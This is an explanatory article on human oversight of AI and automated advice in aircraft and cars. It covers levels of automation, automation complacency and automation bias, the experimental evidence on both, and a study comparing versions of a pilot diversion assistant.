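# Human oversight of AI recommendations in cockpits and vehicles: interface requirements and the risk of automation complacency

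## What it means to oversee a machine's advice

Pilots and drivers increasingly work with systems that propose an action or carry one out while they watch. Human oversight is the pilot's or driver's ability to understand, question, override and stop the system in the time available. Aviation and road authorities rely on it because these systems make errors, and the person at the controls is often the last one who can catch them. The difficulty of catching an error depends a good deal on the form the advice takes.

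Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill on an airliner two hours from its destination. An app on the captain's tablet uses weather reports, runway lengths, fuel and flying time to rank the airports within reach. The aircraft stays on its course until the captain has read the list, perhaps called the airline, and picked an airport.

Suppose two aircraft are converging, and the collision-avoidance system in one of them sounds an order to climb. This is a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The crew has a few seconds to respond, and crew procedures allow little debate.

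Another example is a car that steers itself and holds its speed on a motorway. It comes up behind a lorry, signals, and starts moving into the next lane. The driver has touched nothing, and the car will finish the manoeuvre unless the driver intervenes.

The tablet's advice takes effect only if someone approves it. The pilot must obey the order to climb at once, and the lane change goes ahead unless the driver vetoes it.

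### From information to automated action

Machines in cockpits and cars produce several kinds of output, and everyday speech runs them together:

- Information describes the vehicle or its surroundings, such as fuel remaining or the distance to the car ahead.
- An alert draws attention to one item that may need a response, such as a light in the mirror for a car in the blind spot.
- A recommendation proposes a specific action and leaves the decision to the human.
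- A command names one action that procedure obliges the human to take immediately.
- An automated action needs no human hand to carry it out.

The wording of a message is a poor guide to whether it is an alert, a command, a recommendation or an automated action. A ground-proximity system may call out "sink rate", which is an alert, and moments later "pull up", which is a command. A more useful test is what happens if the person does nothing. For example, a navigation app may announce a faster route and switch to it after ten seconds unless the driver taps "no". The message reads like a recommendation, but it belongs with the automated actions because the app acts if the driver doesn't respond.

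### Four stages a machine can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It is based on a simple four-stage account of human thinking: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, independently of the others.

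The diversion app does nearly all the acquiring and analysing. It also does part of the deciding, because it ranks the options, but none of the acting. The collision-avoidance system does nearly all of the first three stages and, in many aircraft, leaves the pilot to fly the climb, while the lane-changing car does all four stages.

This breakdown helps locate errors. If the app holds an out-of-date runway report, the error enters at the first stage, but the captain encounters it only at the third, in a ranking that looks normal. The more stages the machine completes before a person looks, the further back that person must trace to find the error.

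### From approving to vetoing

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up an older, ten-step scale in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the first step the computer offers no help. At the next three it lists all the options, narrows them to a few, and suggests one. At step five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At step six it gives the human a limited time to veto, then goes ahead. At higher steps the human learns of the computer's actions only afterwards, or not at all.

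Step five is action by consent, where the machine waits for approval, and step six is action by exception, where it acts unless the person objects. A distracted person delays the action at step five but leaves the machine unsupervised at step six, because the machine has no direct way to distinguish agreement from inattention, or from a driver who has fainted.

A person who must approve each proposal makes decisions, and so has a regular reason to look at the evidence. If they only have to step in when a proposal is bad, their job becomes monitoring for an event that may not come for hours. People monitor badly when the machine is usually right, a tendency researchers call automation complacency.

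There is some experimental support for keeping people involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people did a simulated control task with different divisions of labour between human and computer, and the automation failed several times. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen option, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been doing that part of the task themselves recovered less well. A simulation with thirty people can't establish the size of the effect for an airline crew or a driver, but it shows why good performance in normal operation is weak evidence of how well people will cope when the automation fails.

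Consent is not always the right choice, since a car about to hit a pedestrian cannot wait for the driver to approve braking. Consent also fails when a pilot accepts every proposal by reflex, because the pilot is no longer really making the decisions. Exception is easiest to defend where waiting is more dangerous than an occasional wrong action. It is hardest to defend where the veto window is too short for the person to spot the error.

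### Two sets of levels whose numbers do not match

Regulators and engineers have condensed these ideas into numbered levels. Aviation and road transport use different scales, so readers who interpret a level from one using the other's scale will misunderstand it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started from the four stages in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which sorts systems by how much authority the human keeps. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Level 1A systems improve the person's perception or understanding. Level 1B systems help the person choose, even if the choice is only whether to accept or amend a suggested radio frequency. At Level 2A, the system can carry out actions under the human's direction, and the human can override all of them. At Level 2B, the system has some authority of its own,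 and it and the human reassign tasks between them as they work; EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot. At Level 3A, a human steps in only in response to an alert, like an operator overseeing a fleet of drones, and at Level 3B no human takes part.

The scheme is still changing. A conference paper by EASA (2026) includes a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. In June, EASA (2026) opened a new issue of the concept paper for comment. The new issue extends the guidance to Level 3.

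For cars, the common reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that classifies systems by who performs the continuous work of driving. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the human's role from Level 0 to Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, the system drives and the person must be available to take over on request. Above Level 3, the person only rides.

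| Number | EASA: what the AI does | SAE: what the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | At most gives warnings and momentary help |
| 1 | Informs the human (1A) or supports a choice (1B) | Controls steering or speed while the human drives |
| 2 | Acts while the human keeps full (2A) or partial (2B) authority | Controls steering and speed while the human supervises throughout |
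| 3 | Decides and acts; the human steps in on an alert (3A) or is absent (3B) | Drives under set conditions; the human takes over on request |
| 4 | No such level | Drives itself within limited areas |
| 5 | No such level | Drives itself everywhere |

The SAE and EASA levels differ from Level 1 onward. Adaptive cruise control, an SAE Level 1 feature, already works the accelerator and brakes, while EASA's Level 1 covers support for a human who decides. A system that only recommends a route has no SAE level, because the standard excludes systems that merely inform, alert or warn. It also excludes emergency braking, which intervenes only briefly, although popular charts, including NHTSA's, show both warning systems and emergency braking under Level 0. The schemes differ even more at Level 3, where SAE's assumes a person in the car who can take over, while EASA's may have a remote operator or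 nobody.

The two schemes also apply their levels to different things. EASA gives a system one fixed level, based on the most it can do, and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. SAE International applies the level to whichever feature is engaged, so one car can move between levels several times in a journey.

Neither scheme distinguishes very well between action by consent and action by exception. EASA's Level 2A covers an assistant that configures the aircraft for approach once the pilot has made the decision, which is close to action by consent. It also covers an automatic landing that continues unless the pilot stops it, which is action by exception. The pilot formally has full authority in both cases, but in the second the pilot's job is to watch.

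The order to climb is even harder to classify. EASA's levels apply only to systems that contain machine learning, so a collision-avoidance system built from hand-written rules has no AI level. If a manufacturer built one with machine learning, the system would recommend the climb and the pilot would fly it. Read literally, EASA's levels would place that system at Level 1B, where the human has full authority, but in practice procedure would leave the pilot almost no discretion.

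A level of driving automation describes the role a designer expects a person to fill. SAE International states that someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout that reprints the SAE chart, tells people that they are driving whenever driver support features are engaged, even with their feet off the pedals. This makes clear who is responsible, but it is not evidence that anyone is paying attention.

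### The four tasks of oversight

To see whether oversight can work, it helps to ask what the person actually has to do. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), describes human oversight as active involvement in monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. In a moving vehicle, intervening has two parts, because a person who stops the machine needs something to do instead. That gives four tasks: notice that something is wrong, judge the advice, choose an alternative, and act in time. They share one budget:

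time to notice + time to judge + time to choose + time to act < time until harm

In the lane-changing car, noticing is the weak point. Suppose a motorcycle is 60 metres behind in the next lane and closing at 15 metres per second, so that it will arrive in four seconds. A driver who looks at the centre screen for the first 2.5 seconds has 1.5 seconds left to see the motorcycle, realise that the car has missed it, decide whether to brake or steer back, and act, which may be too little time even for someone with excellent judgement.

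The captain with the tablet, by contrast, knows that a decision is due, has minutes to spare, and can see other airports on the same list. Suppose the app ranks an airport first because its database lacks the notice that the airport's long runway closed overnight. Oversight fails at the task of judging, because the screen shows the ranking without the data behind it. Showing the age and source of the runway data might help, but a louder alarm would not.

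The crew told to climb may not be able to see the other aircraft through cloud, and they have too few seconds to work out the geometry. Procedure therefore does most of the judging and choosing for them. They notice the order easily because the system speaks it aloud. They still have to act in time, and they fail at this when a pilot first looks out of the window for the other aircraft or climbs too gently.

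A person who catches an error in a machine's advice can still choose a bad alternative. Suppose the captain rightly rejects the top-ranked airport and takes the second. If both rankings came from the same stale database, the captain is still relying on the machine despite having overruled it. To choose more reliably, the captain would need information about the weather and runways from a source other than the app.

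These failures need different remedies, so a general instruction to keep a human involved achieves little. EASA tells aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests they ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

### What changes when the system has learned its behaviour

Much of the automation in today's cockpits follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. All the difficulties above arise with this kind of automation, and machine learning adds others.

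Learned behaviour is hard to specify. Engineers can trace conventional flight software back to written requirements. A learned model gets its behaviour from its training data, and EASA warns that requirements may not describe that behaviour fully and that it may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality or model updates. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that the developer has frozen at the time of approval. Nobody can therefore give the pilot or driver a complete list of the situations in which the system will fail. Months of good experience with the system on familiar routes may not be a good guide to how it performs on an unfamiliar one.

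Learned systems can also give wrong answers with high confidence scores outside the conditions of their training. Many image classifiers assign a score to each category they were trained on, and the scores must add up to 100%. When an image fits none of those categories, the classifier still divides the full 100% among them and sometimes gives nearly all of it to one, so a score of 98% can accompany a serious error. Developers respond by stating an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work, but this protects the user only if somebody or something detects when the vehicle has left those conditions.

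Fluent language is a newer complication. The virtual co-pilot in EASA's Level 2B example discusses plans with the pilot in ordinary speech. Human colleagues often hesitate or hedge when they are unsure, and crews listen for that. A language model can give a wrong answer in the same even tone as a right one, so the pilot loses that cue and has to check the content, which takes longer.

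## Why people stop checking reliable advice

Checking a machine's advice takes time, and when the machine is good, nearly every check finds nothing wrong. Suppose a cockpit app recommends routes, altitudes and diversion airports, and one recommendation in 200 is wrong. At first the captain compares each recommendation with the weather reports and runway notices, and the app is right each time. The comparisons get shorter, and after some months the captain accepts the recommendations without checking them. More than a third of captains would see no errors in their first 200 recommendations, so many would stop checking before they had ever seen the app fail.

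### Complacency, bias and the errors that follow

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less often or less carefully than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output to make a decision instead of finding and weighing the information oneself. A driver who stops watching the road because the car has steered well for an hour is complacent. A captain who accepts the top-ranked airport without opening the weather reports shows automation bias, even if the captain has been alert for the whole flight.

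Either habit can produce two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the app gives no warning that an airport has closed its long runway, and the captain never reads the closure notice. A commission error is following wrong machine advice despite available evidence against it. For example, the captain accepts an airport that the app recommends even though a weather report on the same tablet shows thick fog there.

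Both errors can happen only when the machine is wrong, so a person can be complacent for years without making either one. A person can also miss a failure while monitoring as well as anyone could, so a missed failure does not prove complacency.

Some cases are harder to classify. If smoke in the cabin leaves the crew only a few minutes to land, and the captain accepts the app's first suggested airport without checking it, this is not complacency, because the situation doesn't warrant a longer look. In another case, a captain with plenty of time reads the runway notice, sees the closure, and assumes that the app must have newer information. This captain monitored well but still gave the app's output too much weight, which is automation bias without complacency.

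Researchers define complacency and automation bias differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the two by the machine's mistake, with wrong advice triggering automation bias and missing advice exposing complacency. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "automation bias" for any tendency to rely too much on AI. The broader definition is convenient in policy debates, but it hides a difference that matters to designers. Making the runway notice more prominent could help a captain who never looked at it, but would do little for one who read it and deferred to the app anyway.

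### What happened when the automation failed

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand over four half-hour sessions while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. The share it detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions the routine missed than those with a varying rate.

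The constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor, so high reliability alone can't explain the result. An unchanging routine seems to have made people monitor less carefully even when it missed a lot. Parasuraman and colleagues also took away the steering and fuel tasks. With only the automation to watch, people detected its failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

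That experiment compared two kinds of automation, but measuring how an aid affects vigilance also requires a group without one. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes such a comparison with 80 students. They used a joystick to track a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

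Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | None given |
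| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student in the aided group resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one. In the discussion, Skitka gives this group's accuracy on the six events the aid did not flag as 65%, but the averages work out to 59%. The lower figure matches the 41% miss rate that the trade magazine Aviation Today reported for the experiment.

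The aided group still scored better overall. The aid led to about eleven more correct responses on events where it was right and about six fewer on events where it was wrong. That is a net benefit if every event matters equally. But if an error on one of the twelve events where the aid was wrong did more than about 1.8 times the harm of an error elsewhere, the aid would have left people worse off. Average accuracy can't show whether an aid makes a cockpit safer, because it counts a missed radio call and a missed engine failure as one error each.

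Students in a laboratory have little to lose by trusting a screen, but Skitka and a collaborator, Kathleen Mosier, also studied professional pilots. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the alerting display showed a false engine-fire message. According to Aviation Today, the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. When describing their decisions, pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that the simulator had never shown.

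The unequal stakes of a fire warning do not seem to explain why the pilots in the simulator acted on it. Flying with one engine is manageable, while ignoring a real fire can destroy the aircraft, and pilots do seem to weigh hazards this way when sources conflict. In *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, a survey of 108 pilots, most reported acting on the certified system in the instrument panel, partly because it indicated the greater hazard. But the pilots in the simulator rejected this reasoning in the questionnaire. Their false memories are also evidence against it, because someone who has knowingly acted on a single warning has no need to recall others.

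The false-fire trial had no comparison group without the message, so it can't show how much the automation contributed. In a separate study that Aviation Today cites, 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews using paper checklists, which gives a rough idea of the effect.

### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains complacency and automation bias mainly through attention. It finds complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one. Neglecting the automated task usually has no visible consequence, so people shift their attention to the manual tasks, where neglect shows at once. For example, if an operator lets go of the joystick, the target drifts away.

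Each time a person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping seems a little safer. Noticing a failure interrupts this learning and restores the person's attention for a while. This would explain why automation of varying reliability kept people alert in the 1993 experiment, since they had a new reason to doubt it every ten minutes or so. It would also explain why the effect disappeared when people had only one task.

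Automation bias fits the same account, because comparing sources also takes attention, and accepting a recommendation avoids that work. A person may not look at the other sources, may look and dismiss them, or may look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows. The last case complicates tests of oversight, because an eye-tracking camera would record it as a successful check.

Attention does not explain all of Skitka's results. If the aid had let students shift attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not. Students with the aid also rated the task as difficult as the others did. They may have put in less effort. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Skitka compares this to social loafing, the tendency to try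 less hard when others share a task. However, the students answered these questions after the trials, so some may have based their answers on how they had just behaved.

The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. Oversight therefore requires more than calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A person may have a fair or even harsh opinion of a system and still not act on that opinion when the advice arrives.

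### Experience, second pilots and warnings

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. In ordinary practice with a good system, people mostly see it be right, which teaches them to stop checking. Expertise may still help people notice failures. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, tested 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator, and Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports that they were fairly good at noticing failed instruments but weaker at working out what had gone wrong.

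Adding a second crew member may not help. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs did no better. Across all conditions, people missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the second person was not working as an independent check. Both could see the same aid, and each may have left some of the watching to it or to the other person.

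The student co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, and they had none of the monitoring training that airline crews receive. A parallel simulation with professional pilots found automation bias in two-person crews as well, but had no solo pilots for comparison. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that a second person halves the risk, but it is a weaker basis for judging how much a well-trained crew gains from having two people.

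The same student experiment compared three groups. The first was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and the second that they must. The third learned about omission and commission errors, why people make them, and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of six wrong instructions, and only the third did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to each message on the screen had no effect.

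Explaining the errors cut commission errors from about 64% of opportunities to 43%, a useful gain that still leaves a serious problem. In Skitka's report, the training did not reduce omission errors, but according to a journal summary of the student and professional experiments, it reduced omission errors rather than commission errors. The benefit is therefore less certain than either result alone suggests. Parasuraman and Manzey write that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with this, since the trained students still followed two or three wrong instructions each.

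The evidence on accountability is similarly mixed. Telling professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who reported feeling accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, when they grouped pilots by their answers. Careful pilots may feel accountable because they are careful, in which case an airline could not produce the same benefit by telling pilots that they are accountable.

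### What a check is worth

Sometimes skipping a check is sensible. Whether it is depends on the error rate, the cost and quality of the check, and the harm an error would do. The first part of the sum is:

checking time per error caught = time per check ÷ (error rate × share of errors the check catches)

Suppose each check of the app that is wrong once in 200 recommendations takes 20 seconds and catches 90% of errors. The captain then spends 20 ÷ (0.005 × 0.9), or about 4,444 seconds (74 minutes), on checks for each error caught.

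Whether 74 minutes of checking is too much depends on the error. Suppose the app recommends a slightly inefficient altitude, which wastes fuel worth about five minutes of the crew's time. Spending 74 minutes to prevent that isn't worthwhile, and a captain who skips the check isn't complacent. Now suppose the error sends a critically ill passenger to an airport with a closed runway. The crew would have to divert again, and the passenger might die on the way. Spending twenty seconds to check each diversion is then well worth it, even though the app's error rate and the length of the check are the same.

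The error rate has an equally large effect on the sum:

| Wrong recommendations | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Under 4 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | About 7 minutes |
| 1 in 200 | About 74 minutes |
| 1 in 2,000 | About 12 hours |
| 1 in 20,000 | About 123 hours |

The last row is the dangerous one when lives are at stake. A captain who checks ten recommendations every working day would catch an error about once in ten years, so the checks seem pointless to the captain. An airline with 1,000 such captains on duty would meet a wrong recommendation every second day. If that error could cause a crash, 123 hours of checking is worthwhile for the airline, but it will never feel worthwhile from one captain's experience. Airlines therefore can't leave the decision to habit and need procedures that name the recommendations crews must always check, however good the system has been.

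A check can also catch far fewer errors than it seems to. If the captain verifies a runway in an app that uses the same outdated database as the AI, the check might catch 10% of errors instead of 90%. At one error in 200, the time spent checking per error caught then rises from 74 minutes to about 11 hours.

Errors also tend to cluster, so checking selectively can be efficient. Suppose that one recommendation in ten concerns an unfamiliar airport, and that these contain 80% of the errors. Catching an error then takes about nine minutes of checking on average at unfamiliar airports and about five and a half hours at familiar ones. A captain who always checks at unfamiliar airports and rarely elsewhere would catch most of the errors with about a tenth of the effort of checking everything. But the captain has to know where the errors cluster, which is hard with a learned system because nobody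 has fully identified where it fails. Some checks at familiar airports therefore remain worthwhile. A captain who never makes any cannot find out that an update has made the app worse.

The sum treats all seconds as equal, which they are not in a moving vehicle. A car at 30 metres per second covers 600 metres during a 20-second check. In the lane-change example the motorcycle arrived in four seconds, so the driver had no time for such a check. The driver has to watch the road before the car proposes anything, or decide beforehand not to use the feature in heavy traffic. The sum also leaves out the harm from wrongly rejecting good advice, which becomes important with systems that give frequent false alarms.

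### Does "complacency" explain anything?

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that complacency is a folk model, an everyday notion presented as a scientific one. They object that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things that researchers can measure. For example, an investigator may conclude that a pilot missed a warning light because of complacency when the only evidence of complacency is the missed light, which makes the explanation circular.

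Dekker and Hollnagel also argue that a notion like complacency cannot be falsified and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Accident reports support the second criticism. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, collects cases in which investigators or pilots used the word. They include a police helicopter that flew on at night through worsening conditions, a pilot who miscalculated an A320's take-off performance, and a military parachuting organisation that was lax about training. It is hard to see a single psychological mechanism that these cases share, and several have little to do with automation.

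Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a different problem in 2000. A person with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously, and should look less often at the ones that seldom fail. Even someone who monitors perfectly will therefore miss some failures while rightly looking elsewhere. To show complacency, a researcher cannot just count missed failures, but has to establish how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often than that. In the checking sum above, for example, a captain who ignores the altitude recommendations will miss every error in them and is still behaving sensibly.

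The objection weakens the early experiments, because they mainly measured missed failures, but it does not refute them. In the 1993 experiment, people had good reason to check the consistently unreliable routine often, yet they still detected fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. In Skitka's experiment, a student who had the aid's help on the 88 events where it worked correctly, and who matched the unaided group on the other twelve, would have scored about 95 instead of 88.7. So there was room to do better, although nobody has shown that a person could do both while also working the joystick. Neither experiment set a penalty for missing an event, so neither can show how often people should ideally have looked.

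The attention account is more than an empty relabelling because it predicts that complacency should fade when people have only one task and when reliability varies. The 1993 results fit both predictions. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model built from simple learning units. The model reproduces the basic effect, the influence of varying reliability and task complexity, and the benefit of occasionally handing control back to the person. Fitting known results is weaker evidence than predicting new ones, but the model shows that a definite mechanism could produce the pattern.

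The critics have a stronger case when it comes to individual incidents. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that complacency often seems the natural explanation for what may be complex decision-making under uncertainty. How a person uses the computer's help depends on the details of the decision, the person's skill and the design of the tool. When a crew accepts bad advice, an investigator can ask what the display showed, how long a check would have taken, what else the crew had to do, and how often the advice had been wrong before. Calling the crew "complacent" adds little once those answers are known, and mostly assigns blame if they are not. The concept is useful for describing a measured shortfall in checking across many people or flights, but it is a poor choice for the probable cause of a single crash.

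### More automation and harder failures

If people monitor less as machines do more, failures should harm performance more in highly automated systems. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* by pooling 18 experiments. They ranked automation by how many of four stages it covered, from acquiring information to acting, and how much of each it took over. More automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but it also left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These problems were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

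More automation improves routine performance, but people perform worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Recommendations are just past the level of automation where this harm starts to grow. A captain who is used to the app's ranking and suddenly has to choose an airport without it may not have formed a view of the options.

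Most of the evidence comes from simplified laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the effect among expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation and its measures limited what the result could show, and that the study had not created the conditions under which the effect should appear.

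The two camps also disagree about whether experiments on simple systems can predict performance in complex ones. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that they can, because they think the two differ in kind. On their view, a cockpit designer should study cockpits and be wary of general laws. But designers must choose how much to automate before a cockpit exists to study. The pooled result gives them a reasonable starting assumption, and the nuclear study is a good reason to test it with real crews before relying on it.

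Others have built on the effect despite the dispute. Johnson (2025), writing about industrial systems, treats the trade-off as clear from earlier research. Driving studies, however, have disagreed about whether drivers' workload changes when the car steers, so Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

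Better experiments are hard to run because a system's first failure can surprise a participant only once. After that, the participant knows to look for another. Researchers who want to measure how a trusting crew reacts therefore get roughly one good observation per crew, after hours of uneventful flying in an expensive simulator.

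## Advice that pilots are meant to weigh

In a diversion, a flight lands somewhere other than its planned destination. A captain checking the tablet's advice can start from either the recommended airport or the situation that forced the diversion. This choice affects which errors the check can find. Diversions are a good place to study this effect because the crew often has time to think.

Many airlines teach pilots to make such decisions with a routine called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The hyphen stands for a pause to reflect before deciding. If a passenger falls ill, the crew first establish how ill the passenger is, where the aircraft is and how much fuel it has. They list the airports within reach, compare runways, weather and hospitals, pause, and choose one. On the way, they keep checking that the choice still makes sense.

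Taking the steps in this order is forward reasoning, which starts from the facts and ends with a decision. Backward reasoning starts from the machine's answer and looks for facts that support or undermine it. An app that opens with a ranked list invites backward reasoning, because the crew see a possible decision before they gather any facts.

A pilot who reasons backward from a recommended airport, asking what is wrong with it, can be very careful and still miss something. The screen lists possible problems, such as a short runway, fog or a crosswind, and the pilot may never consider one that it leaves out. A pilot who starts by asking what matters that day is more likely to think of it.

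Some cases are harder to classify as forward or backward reasoning. A pilot who settles on an airport and then finds it at the top of the AI's list has reasoned forward, although an observer would see only someone accepting a recommendation. A pilot with no AI can reason backward by sorting a table of airports by flying time and looking for objections to the nearest one. A crew can also reason forward from outdated facts if they return to a plan they made before an engine failure that took several minutes to handle.

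### One assistant in four versions

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared the two ways of supporting a diversion. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, mostly first officers, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot flew alone in a desktop simulation of an Airbus A320, with the assistant on a tablet alongside. Every version of the assistant had a map and a table of nearby airports showing runways, weather, flying time and fuel on arrival. Eight pilots used each version:

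- The version without AI showed only the map and table, and only once an emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports after the pilot had entered the type of emergency, and marked up to three of them.
- The continuous version was on screen throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems in yellow or red, but never ranked or recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

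All the pilots faced the same three scenarios. In one, an engine failed during the climb out of Geneva. The assistant recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sound choice, and 30 of the 32 pilots picked it. In another, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the assistant recommended Casablanca. Zhang and colleagues expected pilots to resist this recommendation, because four pilots they consulted beforehand preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer than Faro. They included seven of the eight pilots without AI, so the recommendation doesn't seem to have swayed the decision.

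In the last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The assistant ranked Hanover first, which is Hamburg's usual alternate and has good ground connections to it. The trap was that every other aircraft bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and many would head for Hanover. The assistant had no traffic data. The researchers had told the pilots that the assistant considered only what was in the table, and had encouraged them to think further. When a pilot asked about traffic, the researchers said that Hanover was running out of room.

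| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | Risk of choosing Hanover, relative to no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 (0.92 to 39.18) |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 (0.56 to 28.40) |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 (0.39 to 23.07) |

Three pilots in the recommendation group set the list aside and worked out their own options, and two of them were the only pilots in that group to think of traffic. One would expect this if the order of reasoning matters, although pilots who ignore a list may also be more independent in other ways.

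Choosing Hanover is a borderline commission error because there was evidence against the airport, but it was not on the screen and pilots had to radio for it. Although the pilots had heard that the assistant left things out, most of those who received recommendations did not ask what was missing.

### How a red highlight changed the choice

Half the pilots with continuous hints also chose Hanover, although their version of the assistant made no recommendations. The highlights may partly explain this. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, with "medium to good" braking conditions, which the assistant marked in red. Pilots without AI saw the same words in plain type and either dismissed them briefly or did not mention them. Many pilots with highlights also judged the braking conditions harmless but found the red hard to ignore. One admitted to looking at Hanover partly for that reason.

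A hint can therefore act as a recommendation. If the system marks faults at four airports and none at a fifth, it in effect recommends the fifth, and a pilot who looks for the row without red is reasoning backward from that recommendation. The designers had avoided ranking the airports so as not to bias the pilots, but setting the threshold for turning a cell red also required a judgement. In the Hamburg scenario that judgement was poor, because the threshold gave a trivial problem at Berlin more prominence than a serious one at Hanover.

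### Decision times

After the engine failure, pilots with any form of AI decided faster than those without it, by about 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with hints and 119 with both. The 85-second difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the Hamburg scenario, where pilots were not under time pressure, the four groups took about equally long.

Pilots decided no faster with recommendations than with hints in any scenario. Pilots who saw an unexpected recommendation had to verify it, which used up the time it had saved. In the heart-attack scenario, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though this difference also fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Many had already picked Casablanca during normal flight as the place to divert to if something urgent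 happened, so the recommendation only had to confirm their plan.

The comparison is slightly biased in favor of the continuous and combined versions. Timing started when the pilot called up the assistant or switched it to emergency mode, and by then pilots with hints had already spent time studying the airports. Moving that work to cruise is still a real advantage, because pilots have less time to spare in an emergency. But an airline would also have to account for the attention the hints take on the many flights where nothing goes wrong.

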